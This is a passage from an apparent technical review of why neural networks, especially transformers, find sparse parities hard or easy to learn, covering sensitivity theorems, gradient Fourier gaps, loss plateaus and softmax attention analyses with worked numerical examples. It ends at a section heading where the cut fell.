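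A transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity, and Chiang and Cholak's hand-built transformer shows that two are enough. Its positional vectors depend on the length of the whole input, which is unusual in practice. Another two-layer construction avoids this but needs attention that selects positions outright instead of weighting them. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' four-layer transformer has neither requirement. It uses ordinary softmax attention and also works when each position can attend only to earlier ones.

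None of this rules out a one-layer transformer for sparse parity. A k-parity has sensitivity k regardless of input length, which is well within the limit when k is fixed. The one-head solution with a wave-shaped feed-forward layer is also consistent with the theorem, because the wave needs more segments as k grows and a feed-forward layer of fixed size can produce only a limited number. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a bound by Hsu on the trade-off between the number of heads and the complexity of the readout. If the readout is built from ratios of polynomials of degree p, the number of heads times p must be at least k/4. For k = 4, a single head satisfies this bound even with p = 1.

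### Sensitive functions in parameter space

Deeper transformers can represent full parity, so something else must explain why training so often fails to find it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, looked for the reason in the loss landscape, which is the loss viewed as a function of the parameters. In a long input, flipping one bit barely changes an attention average. To reverse its answer, as parity requires, the network has to amplify this small change, either with large weights or through layer normalization. Layer normalization divides each vector by the spread of its entries, so it amplifies strongly when the spread is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin proved that if the average sensitivity grows faster than about √d, then the weights, the amplification from layer normalization, or both must grow with input length.

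Strong amplification makes a solution fragile. Hahn and Rofin proved a lower bound on the mean squared change in the output when all parameters except the positional vectors move a tiny distance in a random direction. For a function with outputs ±1 and very long inputs, the bound is about s/d, where s is the function's average sensitivity and d is the input length. For full parity, the bound is about 1 however small the movement, so solutions are isolated points surrounded by parameters that compute something else. For a k-parity, it is about k/d, which tends to zero as d grows with k fixed. The theorem therefore predicts no such difficulty for sparse parities.

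In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, the sharpness of trained solutions rose steadily with length for full parity and hardly at all for three less sensitive functions. Training on full parity sometimes succeeded. At 25 bits, Hahn and Rofin averaged over 39 successful runs, in which sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. They note that their theorems hold in the limit of long inputs and describe the loss landscape rather than how training moves through it.

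*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026) examines how much of the parameter space computes a given kind of function. It considers the function's sensitivity on each input instead of the average. An input has sensitivity zero if no single bit flip changes the output. Parities have no such inputs, because flipping a relevant bit always changes the output.

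Kövér and colleagues proved that if a transformer's parameters are drawn uniformly from a bounded region, then with probability 1 it has many inputs of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. A transformer with L layers and vectors of width w has at least d^((w−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs. This is because layer normalization strongly amplifies a vector only if its entries are nearly equal, and the parameter settings that produce such vectors for a given input take up very little volume. For the other settings, the effect of a single flip on the output shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer. The result also holds for some normal distributions of the parameters.

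A random transformer therefore has zero probability of computing full parity correctly at arbitrarily large lengths. The result formally covers sparse parities too, including those with k = 2 or 3. But it also covers the function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn easily at moderate lengths, as Kövér and colleagues confirmed experimentally. Because the result applies equally to all these functions, it can't explain why one is harder to learn than another at d = 50.

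The theorem has little bearing on small k for two reasons. First, it keeps the parameters fixed while the input grows. The hand-built solutions for sparse parity need attention scores that rise with the logarithm of d, so any fixed scores must fail at some length, but an experimenter trains a separate model for each d. Second, a transformer fails by the theorem's standard if it gets even one input wrong or answers it with too little confidence. For w = 64 and L = 2, the guaranteed share of insensitive inputs at d = 100 would be about 3 in a billion, even if the guarantee already applied at that length. A network could therefore fail by this standard and still pass any ordinary accuracy test.

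Kövér and colleagues call functions without insensitive inputs provably unlearnable, but their proof is about random initialization, and gradient descent can reach a set of zero volume. On the loss (w − 3)², for example, it converges to w = 3, although a random starting value has zero probability of being exactly 3. Their argument about trained networks relies on an analogy with Bayesian inference, in which evidence can never give weight to parameters that had zero probability at the start, though they acknowledge that training isn't exactly Bayesian inference. In their experiments, transformers trained on full parity did not reach the correct sensitivities. They report similar patterns for sparse parities, but Barak and colleagues trained small transformers to full accuracy on sparse parities with up to 30 bits and k up to 4. The theorem is therefore good evidence that transformers start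 out biased towards insensitive functions, but weaker evidence about what they can learn through training.

### A landscape without bad minima can still be very flat

Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but worse than the best solution. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a model can be unable to learn parities efficiently even without this problem. The result is about tree tensor networks, not transformers. In a tree tensor network, each node combines the vectors from the nodes below it, and the node's output is linear in each of those vectors separately. A node can compute the XOR of two bits, so a tree of n − 1 nodes can compute the parity of n bits.

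Furman and colleagues considered the squared loss over all inputs, for any target that the tree can represent. They proved that a local minimum is a global minimum if its parameters have the smallest norm among all those that compute the same function. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves this minimum-norm property if it holds at the start. Even without the property, there is a path from any imperfect solution to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the theorem about minima with the proof assistant Lean.

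The difficulty can lie in saddle points instead, where the slope is zero but some direction eventually leads downwards. Furman and colleagues examined full parity on n bits at the point where every entry of every node equals ½, so the network gives both answers a score of ½ on every input. They proved that within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). Moving a distance of 0.1 from an ordinary saddle point can lower the loss by about 0.1², or 0.01, but with 32 bits the same move from this point can lower it by at most a constant times 0.1¹⁷.

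The flatness arises because a function that ignores even one bit of a parity has zero correlation with it, which is also why near-misses are useless. At the saddle point, each of the n/2 lowest nodes ignores its two bits, so a change to the network correlates with the parity only if all of these nodes begin to respond to their bits. The first useful change is therefore a product of at least n/2 small numbers.

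Furman and colleagues offer this as a possible mechanism for slow learning. They don't prove that training passes near this point or that transformers have similar saddle points. They also analyze only the parity of all n bits. If just k of the bits were relevant, only the nodes that read those bits would have to respond, so the same reasoning suggests that the flatness would depend on k instead of n.

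### Small k is feasible, large k is not

For fixed k, none of these results rules out successful training. One layer can represent the function, its sensitivity stays at k, and the statistical query bound is polynomial in d. But the exponent makes the required computation rise steeply with d. Going from 50 to 100 input bits multiplies the number of candidate sets by about 8 for k = 3 and by about 75 for k = 6.

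If both k and the number of irrelevant bits grow with d, the number of candidate sets grows faster than any fixed power of d. With d = 50 and k = 49, there is only one irrelevant bit, so there are again only 50 candidate sets. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) restates the consequence for training on inputs and final labels alone: when the number of candidate sets is exponential in d, gradient errors as small as e^(−d/3) can prevent any method that makes only polynomially many gradient evaluations from learning the target.

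*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a version of this bound for k proportional to d that is closer to practice. It uses the loss on a finite sample of polynomial size and allows gradient errors that shrink only polynomially with d. Such errors can keep any gradient-based method from doing noticeably better than a trivial predictor. Like the other bounds, this one assumes imprecise gradients and uniform inputs. It also assumes that the learner sees only the final label. Skewed inputs or written-out intermediate steps can make the problem much easier.

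## How gradient descent finds the bits while the loss stays flat

When k is small, training usually finds the relevant bits, although the loss stays flat for most of the run. Barak and colleagues documented this in 2022 for many kinds of network and proposed a mechanism that much later work builds on. They argued that the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the first step, and that training accumulates this difference long before accuracy improves.

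### The 2022 experiments

Barak and colleagues trained networks online on uniform inputs, with d = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4. Six of their 15 main settings were two-layer MLPs with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and either ReLU or the power function u^k as the nonlinearity. Eight were built around a single neuron with an unusual activation function, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, that lets one neuron represent a parity. The last was a network that multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs. None of the 15 used attention. The researchers combined each setting with 11 batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions, and tried four learning rates for each combination.

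A run succeeded if the network classified all 8,192 random test inputs correctly within 100,000 steps. Such a network almost certainly errs on fewer than 0.1% of all inputs, so the flip test would reveal S. A combination passed if at least 5 of 25 runs succeeded at one of the learning rates, and every combination in the main settings passed. A combination could pass even if 80% of its runs failed, but failures were rare in the main settings when the batches were large enough.

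Three other settings met the criterion only with batches of 16 or more: two MLPs with k hidden units (the minimum for representing a k-parity) and a transformer. The transformer, the one-layer design with 128 heads mentioned earlier, also needed Adam, and Barak and colleagues tested it on a smaller range of training options. The evidence is therefore more limited for transformers than for MLPs.

On these small problems, the number of training steps grew as a power of d, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. In almost every setting, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. MLPs with only 10 hidden units learned the task, so their first layer must have changed during training. A network that kept its random first layer and trained only the output weights would need on the order of d^k hidden units to fit every possible parity with output weights of moderate size.

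### The signal in one neuron's gradient

To explain how gradient descent finds the relevant bits, Barak and colleagues start with a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, so its output is f(x) = max(0, x₁ + … + x_d). The loss is −y·f(x), which is low when the output is large on inputs with label +1 and small on the others. This neuron can't compute a parity, but its gradient reveals S, the set of relevant bits.

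The derivative of the output with respect to the weight wᵢ is xᵢ if the sum of the bits is positive, and 0 if it is negative. The population gradient is therefore

gᵢ = −(average of y · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + x_d > 0])

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, which leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product grows to k + 1 bits. Each gradient entry is thus a Fourier coefficient of the neuron's on-off condition, of order k − 1 for relevant bits and k + 1 for irrelevant ones.

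For d = 5, k = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the label is y = x₁x₂, and the sum of the bits is positive on the 16 of 32 inputs with at most two bits equal to −1. Multiplying y by the relevant bit x₁ gives x₂, while multiplying it by the irrelevant bit x₃ gives x₁x₂x₃.

| Bits equal to −1 | Number of inputs | Sum of x₂ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
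| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing by 32 and reversing the sign gives a gradient of −0.1875 for bit 1 and +0.0625 for bit 3. By symmetry, bit 2 has the same gradient as bit 1, and bits 4 and 5 have the same gradient as bit 3. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the two relevant weights from 1 to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. The Fourier gap, the difference in size between the gradients for relevant and irrelevant bits, is 0.125.

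The gap shrinks as d and k grow. For odd d, the on-off condition equals (1 + M)/2, where M is the majority vote of the bits, so each gradient entry is minus one half of a Fourier coefficient of M. Majority treats all bits alike, so its correlation with a parity depends only on the number of bits j in that parity. The squared coefficients for each odd j add up to a roughly constant total, which is divided equally among all sets of j bits. There are on the order of d^j such sets, so each coefficient has a size of about d^(−j/2). For relevant bits this is d^(−(k−1)/2), and for irrelevant bits it is smaller by a factor of exactly (d − k)/(k − 1). The formula for majority gives these values:

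| d | k | Size of gradient, relevant bits | Size of gradient, irrelevant bits | 1/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 64 |
| 51 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | about 330 |
| 51 | 4 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | about 870,000 |
| 101 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | about 6.6 million |

The last column shows how the required number of examples grows. An average over N examples has a sampling error of about 1/√N. If every entry of the estimated gradient is within half the gap of its true value, the k largest entries correspond exactly to the relevant bits. Reaching this accuracy takes on the order of log d / gap² examples, or d^(k−1) log d. Doubling d at k = 4 therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about 8.

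The signal is within a factor of two of the upper limit given by the statistical query argument. For this neuron, with d = 51 and k = 2, the argument limits the typical size of a gradient entry, averaged over all possible supports, to 0.020. The actual value is 0.011.

The direction of the update varies with k. At k = 4 the signs are reversed, so gradient descent lowers this neuron's relevant weights, and only the size of the change identifies them. For odd k the signal disappears, because k − 1 and k + 1 are both even and majority has zero correlation with every parity of even size. The correlation is zero because flipping every bit reverses the majority vote but leaves a product of an even number of bits unchanged. A bias term breaks this symmetry by shifting the neuron's threshold away from zero, and Barak and colleagues found that some of their networks failed on odd k without one.

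### From one gradient to a trained network

For even k, Barak and colleagues proved that this signal is enough to train a whole two-layer ReLU network. Each first-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. The proof relies on neurons whose starting weights on the relevant bits all have the same sign, which is true of about one neuron in 2^(k−1). The required width therefore grows roughly as 2^k but does not depend on d.

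The first step uses a batch on the order of d^k examples, which makes the gradient precise enough to distinguish the relevant bits from the others. Full weight decay in that step erases the starting weights, so the new first layer consists only of the scaled gradient. The procedure then freezes the first layer and trains the output weights. This problem is convex, so every local minimum is global, and standard results guarantee a low loss.

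The theorem, unlike the experiments, describes training that finds S in a single step, with no plateau. For d = 50 and k = 4, d^k is 6.25 million, while the experiments worked with batches of 32 and often with single examples.

Later proofs have reduced the batch size, but not to that level. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) analyses an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. This optimizer needs batches on the order of d^(k−1) and about k log d steps, again for two-layer networks whose width depends only on k. For k = 2, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses minibatch training of a two-layer ReLU network and notes that a batch size of 1 would require different techniques.

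*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that fully connected networks of bounded size need at least on the order of d^(k−1) online steps for k ≥ 2 if the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction. Researchers have proved this only under specific assumptions, such as noisy population gradients. In October 2026, *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* still listed as an open question whether gradient methods that process individual examples can beat such limits.

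The one-neuron signal also helps little when k is large. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) considers a single ReLU neuron trained by gradient descent with small random perturbations. The probability that the trained neuron noticeably outperforms a trivial predictor falls exponentially with k, unless the number of steps or another training parameter grows exponentially.

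### Why accuracy jumps after a long plateau

To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealized network that divides the d inputs into k equal blocks, computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. They also assumed that each block contains exactly one relevant bit. With the same loss as before, the population gradient is then exactly zero on every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight vᵢ grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights:

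dvᵢ/dt = product of all vⱼ with j ≠ i

If all the relevant weights start at 1, they stay equal and follow dv/dt = v^(k−1). For k = 3, the solution is v = 1/(1 − t). Each weight's growth speeds up the others, so the weights take until t = 1/2 to double, then grow without bound as t approaches 1.

Accuracy lags even further behind. The irrelevant weights stay at +1 or −1 and add noise to each sum. In a block of 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant terms typically add up to about 10 in absolute value, so the sum reliably has the right sign only when v is well above 10. Errors in different blocks also compound, because one wrong sign reverses the product. For d = 300 and k = 3, treating the noise as normally distributed gives:

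| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |
| 0.98 | 50 | almost 100% |

Accuracy first reaches 51% after 71% of the training time. With 10,000 bits per block, it reaches 51% after 97% of the training time. Barak and colleagues proved that, for any k of at least 3, this share approaches 100% as the blocks grow. The result applies to the half of random starts in which the product of the relevant weights is positive.

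For the same network, they also proved that online training succeeds at any batch size, including 1, if the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. But their upper bound on the number of steps is about (d/k)^(2k−1), far more than the d^(k−1) examples estimated from the one-neuron calculation.

In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) used a related equation to describe two-layer networks learning simple polynomials of normally distributed inputs. For a target such as z₁z₂, the equation has one variable for each relevant input and one for the output layer, and the model's prediction depends on the product of these variables. The equation closely matched the measured loss curves for several simple targets. It also roughly predicted when the loss would drop for z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, which networks learn one term at a time. They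 did not derive the equation rigorously, and it becomes less accurate when individual neurons specialize strongly in different inputs. The results support the idea that multiplied weights cause plateaus, but Turnbull and colleagues did not test this idea on parities of bits.

The plateau doesn't always occur. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, the error of MLPs with 1,000 hidden units and the activation u^k fell steadily from the start when batches were large, but ReLU networks plateaued at every batch size. The researchers left the reason for this difference open.

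### Measuring progress during the plateau

If the mechanism is right, the weights should improve while the loss stays flat. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. While the weights are still close to their starting values, each step pushes a relevant weight in the same direction on average, so its drift grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Random sampling errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √t.

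For the single neuron with d = 51 and k = 2, a step on one example moves a relevant weight by an average of 0.056 times the learning rate, with random variation of about 0.7 times the learning rate. The accumulated average movement exceeds the accumulated noise after about 160 steps. For k = 4, this takes about 380,000 steps.

In the experiments, the measure, which can be computed without knowing S, rose steadily while loss and accuracy stayed flat. It looked clearly different when the network trained on noise. Plots of the individual weights showed that the loss began to fall only after the relevant weights had grown larger than all the irrelevant ones. In those networks, someone could therefore have read S from the first layer by the time accuracy improved.

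Barak and colleagues also checked whether the Fourier gap exists outside the case their theorem covers. For small d, they computed population gradients exactly by going through all 2^d inputs. With 15 bits and uniform or normally distributed starting weights, ReLU neurons often had gaps comparable to those of the majority function. Neurons with a sine activation started with somewhat smaller gaps that grew during training, which the theory doesn't explain. They compared the largest gradient on any relevant bit with the largest on any irrelevant bit, so a positive gap guarantees only that the gradient reveals one relevant bit, not all k.

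### Could training be a random search?

A long plateau followed by sudden success could also result from blind search, in which random updates move the weights until they happen to hit a solution. The training times alone can't exclude this. Searching all possible weights would take time exponential in d, far longer than the experiments took, but guessing sets of k bits would take on the order of d^k attempts, which is similar to what Barak and colleagues observed. They therefore looked at how training times varied between runs.

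Two experiments by Barak and colleagues suggest that gradient descent does not find the bits by random guessing. If every step had the same small chance of success, about 7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. In a million trials, they saw no successes near the start, although some runs took much longer than the median. They also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random examples. The loss curves were similar when the starting weights were the same and differed mainly when they changed. If lucky updates were responsible, the curves should have varied more with the examples.

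Widening the network also speeds up training less than it would if the network were searching at random. In a random search, a network with r times as many neurons should finish about r times sooner, because the neurons search in parallel. Barak and colleagues trained MLPs with between 1 and 3 million hidden units on 30, 40 and 50 bits with k = 3, running each configuration 1,000 times. Beyond a moderate width, the typical training time stopped improving, and extra width mainly reduced the number of runs that took exceptionally long.

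Together, these results make blind search over time very unlikely, but they don't rule out that width helps find the relevant bits. Edelman and colleagues attribute the advantage of wide MLPs on small datasets to the neurons' starting weights. Each neuron starts with its own Fourier gap, and a wide layer is more likely to contain a neuron with an unusually large one. This is a kind of parallel search among starting weights, and ordinary gradient descent then amplifies the best candidates.

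*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* uses a construction to show why the variety of neurons matters. A neuron that reads only s of the d inputs has the same gap as in an s-bit problem, which is larger, but only if those s inputs include at least k − 1 of the k relevant bits. With d = 51 and k = 2, a neuron that reads five inputs, one of them relevant, has a gradient of 0.1875 on the other relevant bit, compared with 0.056 for a neuron that reads all 51. Most neurons that read only s inputs would miss the relevant bits, so the network needs on the order of (d/s)^(k−1) log d such neurons.

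For fixed k, this and similar constructions need an effective width and a number of examples whose product is of order d^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Effective width counts how many substantially different functions the hidden units compute, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as about one. This may partly explain why Barak and colleagues gained so little from millions of similar neurons. The trade-off between effective width and examples assumes that successive training steps add up like an average taken at fixed weights. Experiments with k = 3 and at most 11 bits roughly matched this trade-off, but past a certain effective width, networks fitted their training examples sooner without doing well on new inputs any sooner.

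Barak and colleagues also found that for larger d, training times grew faster than the power law fitted to small problems. They count this as evidence against random guessing, which would keep the same exponent. But it also means that training times are close to the theoretical limit only for small problems, at least with a constant learning rate. They suspect this happens because the weights move away from their starting values before the network has seen enough examples to estimate the initial gradient. Later steps would then estimate a different gradient, and the signal would add up less efficiently.

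### Plateaus in transformers

Barak and colleagues proved their theorems for two-layer MLPs and the idealized product network, and they measured the Fourier gap in single neurons. None of this directly explains their transformer results. In a transformer, the gradient on the attention scores also depends on what the feed-forward layer computes.

Experiments with deeper MLPs showed that a later layer can give an earlier one a signal it would otherwise lack. A hidden unit that squares its input produces products of at most two bits, so a layer of such units trained alone gets a zero population gradient on parities of more than two bits. Yet networks with two such layers, trained together, learned parities of up to 4 of 30 bits in all ten runs. For two-bit parities, Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that a simplified transformer has a larger gradient on relevant positions than on irrelevant ones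 at the first training step.

Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for hidden progress in attention. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence of 16, modulo 17, and measured the share of attention that went to the correct positions. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and much of the increase came while the loss barely moved.

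Gopalani and Hu then found that multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 shortened the plateau, while reducing it lengthened the plateau. Giving the network the attention parameters from an earlier, successful run removed the plateau, but giving it the trained feed-forward layer did not. Their main model used attention without softmax, although they report similar results with softmax. Their task is also easier to start learning than parity, because the first output is a copy of the first input.

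In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer softmax transformer with 8 heads to output 16 parities at once, each of 3 out of 16 bits. The total loss fell in sudden drops, each occurring as the model learned one of the parities. During one drop they examined closely, two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to the three relevant bits. The order and timing of the drops depended on the random seed. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant bits, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

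In both studies, finding the right positions took most of the training time, and computing with them was comparatively easy. Neither study measured whether the gradient on the attention scores has a Fourier gap at the start of training, so they are more direct evidence for hidden progress in transformers than for Barak and colleagues' explanation of it.

Baherwani and colleagues also found that more attention heads helped, even when they kept the total width at 128 by making each head smaller. They suggest that the heads search for patterns independently, which seems at odds with the small benefit of width in Barak and colleagues' MLPs. But they did not test this explanation separately, and a model learning 16 parities at once may simply need more heads to attend to all the relevant bits.

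## Attention as a way of selecting bits

In 2021, Edelman and colleagues reported the first transformers trained to compute sparse parities. They used a one-layer model with 16 heads and trainable positional embeddings. The task had k = 3 relevant bits out of d = 10, 15 or 20, and the model trained online for 10,000 steps with 2,048 new examples per step. Their ten published loss curves stay at chance level for a while and then drop abruptly to perfect classification. The model did not learn any parities with more than 50 input bits.

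The same architecture worked on much longer inputs when the label was the logical AND of three hidden bits. In one published run with 400 input bits, 200 examples were enough but 100 were too few. There are about 10.6 million possible sets of three bits for d = 400, compared with 19,600 for d = 50, so the number of candidates can't explain the failure on parity. Unlike in parity, each relevant bit of an AND helps to predict the label on its own. The label is 1 a quarter of the time when such a bit is 1, and never when it is 0.

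Edelman and colleagues also proved that the number of examples a transformer with bounded weights needs to generalize grows only logarithmically with input length. But this guarantee applies to a network that already fits its training data, and it doesn't explain how gradient descent finds one. They left open why training succeeds on parities. Han and Ghoshdastidar later answered this question for a simplified transformer and k = 2.

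### How one gradient step finds two bits

Their model has two attention heads and multiplies the heads' outputs:

f(x) = −(α₁x₁ + … + α_d x_d) · (β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d)

Here αᵢ and βᵢ are the attention weights that the two heads give to position i. The label is −x₁x₂ if bits 1 and 2 are the relevant ones. Each position has a random unit vector vᵢ with m entries. The first head scores position i by the dot product of vᵢ with a query vector θ, the second does the same with another query vector φ, and softmax turns each head's scores into weights. Training changes only the two queries, a total of 2m numbers. The first query starts in a random direction, and the second starts as φ = −θ.

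Multiplying out f(x) gives a term αᵢβⱼxᵢxⱼ for every pair of positions. On uniform inputs, only the terms containing x₁x₂ correlate with the label, so the average squared loss is

1 − 2(α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) + average of f(x)²

At the start, all attention weights are close to 1/d. Raising the first head's score for position 1 then lowers the loss at a rate of about 2α₁β₂, or 2/d², and the same holds for position 2. Irrelevant positions don't appear in the middle term. The last term affects all positions almost equally, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. For d = 30, raising the score of a relevant position therefore lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.002, while raising the score of an irrelevant one has almost no effect.

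The scores can't move independently because they all depend on the same query. When θ moves towards v₁ and v₂, it also raises the score of any irrelevant position whose vector points in a similar direction. Two random unit vectors with m entries typically have a dot product of about 1/√m, so a larger m reduces this interference. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that, with high probability, the pull towards each relevant position is at least (2/e⁴)/d² minus a small error, and the pull towards each irrelevant position is at most a constant times √(log d/m)/d². The factor e⁴ accounts for the worst-case starting weights, since the initial scores can lie anywhere between −1 and 1.

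A learning rate of at least m^1.5·d² cancels the small 1/d² factor in the gradient and raises the relevant scores by an amount of order m^1.5, far more than the irrelevant ones. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a single step is enough to put nearly all of each head's attention on the two relevant positions.

### How each head gets its own bit

The opposite starting queries keep the two heads from settling on the same bit or dividing their attention between both. If θ initially favours position 1 over position 2, φ favours the reverse by the same amount, so α₁ and β₂ are slightly larger than α₂ and β₁. The first head's pull towards bit 1 is 2α₁β₂ and its pull towards bit 2 is 2α₂β₁, so the step strengthens its initial preference. The second head's preference for bit 2 grows in the same way.

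Suppose that d = 30 and that the position vectors are exactly perpendicular, so that each score moves on its own. With a learning rate of 9,000, one step changes the scores roughly as follows:

| | Head 1, bit 1 | Head 1, bit 2 | Head 2, bit 1 | Head 2, bit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change | +27 | +15 | +15 | +27 |
| New score | about 27 | about 15 | about 15 | about 27 |

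The initial difference of 0.3 has grown to about 12, and each head now gives more than 99.9% of its attention to its own bit. If both queries had started in the same direction, the heads would have received identical updates at every step and stayed identical. The output would then always be the negative of a square, which can never equal a label of +1.

The theorem requires m to be at least (log d)⁴ because of this part of the proof. The two starting scores may be almost equal, and Han and Ghoshdastidar prove only that α₁/α₂ is usually at least 1 + 1/m. The difference between the two pulls may then be as small as a constant times 1/(m·d²). Multiplying this difference by the learning rate gives √m, which is (log d)² for the smallest permitted m, and the exponential of (log d)² grows faster than any power of d. The theorem's probability of success is 1 − m^(−C) for some constant C, which improves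 only slowly with d because the starting scores may still be nearly equal.

The resulting bound on the loss holds for every input, not just on average. If the first head puts a weight of 1 − ε on bit 1, its other weights add up to ε, so its output is within 2ε of x₁ whatever the other bits are. The same is true of the second head and x₂. Once each head puts more than half its attention on its own relevant bit, the answer has the right sign on all 2^d inputs, which rules out rare failures that a random test set could miss.

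### Experiments with two relevant bits

To test the role of m, Han and Ghoshdastidar trained the model on inputs of d bits, with d between 4 and 512 and m between 4 and 100. They ran each combination 50 times, training for 20 full passes over 40,000 examples and testing on 20,000 new ones. The model reliably reached perfect accuracy once m exceeded a sharp threshold, which they describe as roughly proportional to (log d)⁴.

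They present the theorem as showing that the model needs exponentially fewer parameters than an MLP. An MLP needs at least d parameters, because gradient descent can't create a missing connection, so every input bit needs its own first-layer weight. But (ln d)⁴ is larger than d until d reaches about 5,500. The model trains two queries with m entries each, so the number of trained parameters guaranteed to be enough falls below d only at around 19,000 bits. This count also leaves out the frozen position vectors, which contain m numbers for each of the d positions, although these are random and contain no information about S.

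In practice, an m much smaller than (ln d)⁴ was enough. At d = 512, (ln d)⁴ is about 1,514, while the largest m in the experiment was 100. But the range of input lengths is too narrow to confirm that the required m grows slowly with d, because (ln d)⁴ grows faster than d over that range. Between d = 4 and d = 512, (ln d)⁴ grows about 410-fold and d grows 128-fold.

A second experiment is better evidence of a saving. Han and Ghoshdastidar fixed m at 60, which leaves 120 trained parameters, and varied d from 40 to 600 and the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000. The number of examples needed for high accuracy rose roughly in proportion to d.

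This is far below the number of examples that Han and Ghoshdastidar could prove sufficient. Their guarantee for training on a finite sample requires about m·d⁴ examples, or 154 million for d = 40 and m = 60. By their comparison, that is worse than the known requirements for MLPs, which are of order d² for a single large step and about d, up to logarithmic factors, for stochastic gradient descent. The proof allows the gradient on a single example to be as large as 8. At the start of training, though, each head averages d random bits and its output is only about 1/√d in size, so a typical gradient is closer to 2/d. Using that value would reduce the requirement to roughly m·d². Han and Ghoshdastidar also attribute the high requirement to their method of proof, and they leave finding a better bound as an open problem.

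### What the simplified model provides in advance

The model's attention scores don't depend on the values of the bits, which makes the search for the relevant bits easier than in an ordinary transformer. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that their model is equivalent to a standard attention layer, but only if a mask removes the bit values from the scores.

The fixed multiplication matters more because if the model added the outputs of the two heads instead, every term would contain a single bit and have zero correlation with the label, so the gradient would contain no information about which positions matter. The theorem therefore shows that softmax attention can find two bits when a suitable output rule is already in place, but not that a transformer can learn the positions and the rule together.

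The theorem also covers only k = 2. For a model that multiplies the outputs of k heads, the same calculation gives each relevant position an initial pull of about 2(k − 1)!/d^k. With d = 40, that is 0.00125 for k = 2 and 0.00006 for k = 3. The pull still shrinks by roughly a factor of d with each additional relevant bit, as expected from the statistical query bound.

### Softmax against other kinds of attention

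Han and Ghoshdastidar compared softmax with two alternatives that earlier theoretical work had often used because they are easier to analyse. One was linear attention, and the other applied the error function, an S-shaped curve, to each score separately. They set d = 30 and m = 20, made bits 2 and 10 relevant, and trained each version 50 times for 100 passes over the data.

With the theorem's learning rate, about 80,000 for these sizes, the two softmax heads quickly specialized in different relevant bits, with weights of nearly 1. The loss converged within a few passes in almost all runs. Linear attention converged in only about half of the runs and took much longer, with losses fluctuating around 0.5. The error-function heads failed to specialize, and their loss stayed near 0.9 in most runs, compared with 1 for constant guessing. With a more ordinary learning rate of 2, the softmax heads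 specialized gradually. The alternatives sometimes found the relevant bits but failed to converge in more than half of the runs.

Han and Ghoshdastidar conclude that softmax is necessary for fast and reliable learning, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion because they tried only two learning rates and derived the larger one from an analysis of softmax. Softmax can handle very large steps because its weights always sum to 1, whereas linear attention's weights can grow with the scores. A learning rate tuned for linear attention might have narrowed the gap between the two.

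Softmax also isn't necessarily the best choice for related tasks. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model based on single-location regression, in which the answer depends on one token in the sequence. It introduces a variant, Bayes-softmax, that makes optimal predictions in that setting.

Restricting attention to a few positions doesn't help when every bit matters. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) compared full attention with several sparse versions, including one that keeps only the five highest-scoring positions. On some tasks, sparse attention learned faster when its positions depended on the input. On the parity of a whole string, no version did better than random guessing on new inputs.

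### An earlier claim for any number of relevant bits

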